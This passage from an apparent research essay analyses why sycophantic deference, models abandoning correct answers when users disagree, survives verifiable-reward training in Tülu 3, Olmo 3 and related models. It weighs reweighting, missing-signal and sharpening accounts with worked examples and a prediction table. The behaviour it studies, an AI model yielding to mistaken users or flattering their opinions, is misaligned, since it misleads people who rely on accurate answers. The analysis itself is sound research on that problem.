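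*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) used DPO to examine the same conflict. It trained models either to keep a correct answer under pressure or to change a wrong one when the user supplied real evidence. Training for one often weakened the other. Training for both helped only partly, and each of the four models still failed to improve both abilities on at least one dataset.

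## Does reweighting explain why deference survives?

Tülu 3 deferred to its users about as much after the verifiable-reward stage as before it. The reweighting claim suggests an explanation, which rests on three premises:

1. Deference is a disposition of the starting checkpoint, so the run inherits it.
2. On the training prompts, the checker's reward is unrelated to deference.
3. Training changes the model only by reweighting its responses according to their reward.

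If all three premises are true, deference should survive the training. It did survive in Tülu 3, but that does not confirm the premises, since false premises can also lead to a true conclusion. Each premise needs qualification. The argument also lacks a step connecting the training prompts, which are mostly exercises, to conversations, where deference appears.

### Which habit the run inherits

The premise about the starting checkpoint is true of most runs, but it covers habits that arose in different ways. Every model that Yao and colleagues tested showed some pull toward a stated answer. Adding a sentence that named an option never pushed a model away from that option, at any checkpoint or on any of the four datasets, even when the sentence attributed the answer to a stranger who was nearly always wrong. A run that starts from a base model inherits at least this pull.

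How much a model yields in conversation depends more on the training recipe. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* measured the extra chance that a model abandons a planted verdict when the user disagrees. The open model K2-Horizon 3.7B already yielded at the earliest checkpoint in the study. In Olmo 3 7B, the extra chance jumped from 24 to 59 percentage points within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, when the developers introduced data containing instructions. In Apertus 8B, it stayed low through pretraining and rose from 10 to 27 points during supervised fine-tuning. A base model's habit may therefore come from instructions that the developers put into its pretraining data.

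Models mostly start giving in to bare objections during SFT or DPO, and Yao and colleagues argue that this behavior "cannot be called an amplification of something the base models do". Their case is strongest for firmly held answers. The base models did give up some loosely held ones, so post-training may have amplified an existing tendency.

Post-training also largely determines which questions a model gives way on. Hermes-3 and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct share a base model. When a user disagreed with the model's verdict on a story about peanut cookies, the chance that the model abandoned its verdict rose from 12 to 94 percent in Hermes-3 and from 49 to 60 percent in Meta's model. The researchers picked this story because the two models differed so much on it, but the general pattern is similar. When the user states an opinion in the first message, the DPO checkpoint's item map predicted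 the released model's map with a partial R-squared of at least 0.92, while most base models' maps reached at most 0.16.

The overall level of sycophancy is also largely in place by the end of SFT. Yang and colleagues compared three model families on three benchmarks, and in all nine comparisons the SFT checkpoint's score was at least 85 percent of the final model's. So the premise is true of Tülu 3, but much of the deference that survived its last stage came from SFT and DPO. The habit was already there when the run began, so pointing to the starting checkpoint doesn't explain how the model acquired it.

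### Whether the reward is related to deference

A reward can be unrelated to a habit in two ways. Responses with the habit may be correct just as often as responses without it, as with the responses that endorsed the user's remark about number theory in the earlier example. Or the habit may never appear, as in an ordinary exercise, where the user states no view to defer to.

Under the covariance rule from Shapira and colleagues, a behaviour that never occurs on a prompt cannot become more or less common on that prompt. This is correct, but it doesn't explain why deference survives, because it concerns exercises where there was none to begin with.

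The premise fails when the training prompts contain claims, because whether deferring earns the reward then depends on whether the user is right. Developers may include such prompts without meaning to. For example, a proof exercise states the conclusion the model should reach, and a school problem may ask whether a pupil's answer is correct.

Tasks that reward following instructions are harder to classify. A checker that counts paragraphs ignores opinions but still rewards obedience, and a network may treat obeying a request and accepting a claim in similar ways. That could explain why the Olmo 3 RL-Zero model for instruction following kept only a third of the base model's pattern of deference, while the mathematics and code models kept nearly all of it. However, Tülu 3's last training stage also rewarded following instructions, and the model's deference barely changed. Perhaps SFT and DPO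 had already taught Tülu 3 to obey, so the last stage had little to add.

A language model graded responses in part of the Olmo 3 chat model's training. If that judge favoured agreeable responses, reweighting would explain why the chat model came to agree more with users' opinions. The increase would then be evidence against the premise that the reward ignores deference, but not against the claim that training works by reweighting. Confirming that the judge favoured agreement would require comparing its scores for agreeing and disagreeing responses to the same prompts.

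### Changes that do not follow the reward

The weakest premise is that training only reweights according to reward. Rewards assigned by coin toss made Qwen2.5-Math-7B write Python far more often, even though they didn't favour Python over words, and entropy under GRPO falls further than reweighting by reward can easily explain. Effects like these could change how much a model defers even if deferring is never rewarded.

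The formula is also an idealisation. Shapira and colleagues treat it as a limit that algorithms such as PPO approach near convergence if the model is flexible enough, but many verifiable-reward runs stop after a few hundred steps.

A more basic problem for the argument is that the formula applies to each prompt separately, so we cannot use it to predict how training on exercises affects conversations.

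Suppose a model answers exercises either by working them out, which succeeds 70 percent of the time, or by following its first impression, which succeeds 30 percent of the time. The tilt with E = e² multiplies the odds of working a problem out by about 1.9. Suppose also that, in conversation, the model adopts a mistaken user's answer 60 percent of the time and otherwise works the problem out. The effect on deference depends on how much of the change in log-odds carries over from exercises to conversations.

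| Change that carries over | Deference in conversation afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Half | 52% |
| All | 44% |
| Half, in the opposite direction | 67% |

The last row could occur if training taught the model to trust what a prompt states. All four outcomes are compatible with exact reweighting on the training prompts, so the argument depends on a further premise, that training on exercises has little systematic effect on conversations.

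That premise has some support, since the RL-Zero mathematics and code models mostly kept the base model's pattern of yielding. But effects sometimes carry over to other tasks. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, training only on mathematics also changed how well a model followed instructions. How far a change spreads depends on the network and the tasks, and can't be worked out from the tilt formula alone.

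### A simpler explanation: no training signal

According to the missing-signal explanation, a behaviour persists under any training method if nothing in the training examples or rewards is relevant to it. SFT on algebra solutions should then leave deference in place, just as GRPO on algebra problems does, even though SFT can teach responses that the model would never have sampled. If this explanation is right, the survival of deference is not evidence that GRPO works by reweighting.

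The best evidence for this explanation is that a similar remedy works with different training methods. Wei and colleagues used SFT and Beigi and colleagues used GRPO, and both reduced deference by training on examples where deferring was wrong.

The explanation is false as a general law. DPO made Olmo 3 capitulate more, although almost none of the preference examples used in training showed a user correcting the model. Rewards assigned by coin toss also changed the use of Python, although they carried no information about it. One could argue that the preference data did contain a signal, spread thinly across the differences between two writers, but if "signal" means anything that turns out to change the model, no result could show that the explanation is wrong.

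A more modest version is easier to defend. It holds that training on narrow tasks unlike conversation usually has little effect on conversational habits, though it can change them by accident or through a feature the tasks share with conversation. The Tülu 3 results fit this version, as do the RL-Zero results for mathematics and code.

Some findings fit reweighting without favouring it over this simpler explanation. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* reports that, in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, the DPO checkpoint's behaviour predicted most of the final item map, and its internal activity accounted for 25 to 28 percent of the remaining error. So the starting checkpoint may already have contained hints of what the last stage would change. We would expect that from reweighting, but also from any modest adjustment to a network's parameters.

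The two accounts differ on how hard deference is to remove. GRPO can reinforce only responses in its own rollouts, so reweighting predicts that it will work only where the model already sometimes resists the user. Beigi and colleagues' LLaMA2 model gave the right answer 6.8 percent of the time when the question contained the user's mistake. If that rate held for every question, 43 percent of groups of eight rollouts would contain at least one correct response for GRPO to reinforce.

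If a model resisted only once in a thousand attempts, fewer than 1 percent of GRPO groups would contain a resisting attempt. Under the reweighting account, GRPO would then make little progress, while SFT on examples written by someone else could still succeed. The missing-signal explanation does not predict this difference. Reweighting therefore seems more useful for explaining when training can remove deference than why deference survives.

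### Sharpening the dominant habit

A third account is that reinforcement learning sharpens the model's existing tendencies. Deference would then survive in models that usually defer, which would come to defer almost always, and would nearly disappear in models that seldom do. This is a serious possibility because ordinary GRPO runs lose entropy.

An average score is a poor test of reweighting. Suppose a model defers on five questions 90, 70, 60, 40 and 20 percent of the time. If deferring and not deferring each count as a single response, power sharpening with an exponent of 2 changes these rates to 99, 84, 69, 31 and 6 percent. The average rises only from 56 to 58 percent, although the model has become more predictable on every question.

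Item maps do not settle the question either. They record the effects of pressure in log-odds, and power sharpening multiplies log-odds by its exponent. With an exponent of 2, effects of 0.5, 1 and 2 logits become 1, 2 and 4. The old map still predicts the new one perfectly, because the fitted prediction can rescale it. We would therefore expect a partial R-squared near 1 from either sharpening or no change. To distinguish them, we would need to know whether the effects grew.

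A better test is the preferred answer's lead over the alternatives, since sharpening should increase it. Yao and colleagues found that in Tülu 3 this lead grew through SFT and DPO, then stayed the same through the verifiable-reward stage. In OLMo-2 it grew at every stage up to release, so the Tülu 3 result may not hold for other models.

Tülu 3's agreement with users' opinions supports the same conclusion. If we treat the benchmark as a single question with two possible responses, the small rise in agreement during the last stage corresponds to an exponent of about 1.09. An exponent of 1.8, which would account for Olmo 3's overall rise, would have taken Tülu 3 to nearly 99 percent. Olmo 3's increase also varied by topic in a way that does not look much like sharpening.

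These tests use short answers and choices between two opinions, whereas researchers have measured the collapse in entropy mostly in long mathematical solutions. Sharpening may be strong in mathematics but weak in conversation. The formula does not imply this difference, but it is plausible if most updates affect text that appears only in solutions.

### What each account predicts

The table shows what three accounts predict in their simplest forms and whether the evidence matches each prediction. The accounts are reweighting each prompt separately, no change without a training signal, and power sharpening that does not depend on the reward.

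| Test | Reward reweighting | Missing signal | Sharpening | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average deference, Tülu 3's last stage | No change: nearly met | No change: nearly met | Clear rise, since deference dominates: not met | Opinion agreement went from 92.0% to 93.5% |
| Item-by-item pattern after DPO | Unchanged: mostly met | Unchanged: mostly met | Same pattern, larger effects: pattern mostly met, size unknown | DPO maps predict released maps at 0.85 to 0.98; OLMo-2 32B is an exception |
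| Neutral prompts, RL-Zero on mathematics and code | Unchanged pattern: mostly met | Unchanged pattern: mostly met | Same pattern, larger effects: pattern mostly met, size unknown | Base map predicts at 0.94 and 0.91 with plain labels, 0.76 and 0.58 with the chat template |
| Neutral prompts, RL-Zero on instruction following | Unchanged pattern: not met | Unchanged, unless rewarding obedience counts as a signal: unclear | Same pattern, larger effects: not met | Base map predicts at 0.33 with plain labels, 0.05 with the chat template |
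| Prompts with mistaken users | Deference falls: met | Deference can fall: met | Deference rises where it dominates: not met | GRPO recovered 37 to 72 percent of the lost accuracy |
| Olmo 3 chat model, partly graded by a language model | Rise if the judge favours agreement: untested | Rise if the grades carry a signal: untested | Largest rise where agreement was strongest: not met | Agreement rose by 11.7 points, most on the topic where it had been lowest |

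The reweighting and missing-signal explanations do equally well on nearly every test, so we can't tell from the survival of deference which is right. The missing-signal explanation is the better account of why deference survived in Tülu 3 because it assumes less.

Reweighting is more useful when a training prompt contains a claim, because it then predicts which way deference should move and roughly how far. The missing-signal explanation predicts only that a relevant signal could have an effect. Beigi and colleagues' results fit reweighting, since training mostly restored answers that their models could already give.

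Sharpening fails most of these tests as a complete explanation of why deference survives, but it may still contribute. The runs with mistaken users suggest that a reward discouraging deference can outweigh sharpening. Sharpening could have a larger effect in runs where entropy collapses more severely than in Tülu 3's.

The results for instruction following are the hardest to explain with any of the three accounts, because something in the tasks seems to have systematically changed the pattern of yielding. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* compares finished training recipes that differ in several respects, so it can show that the change occurred in these runs but not what caused it.
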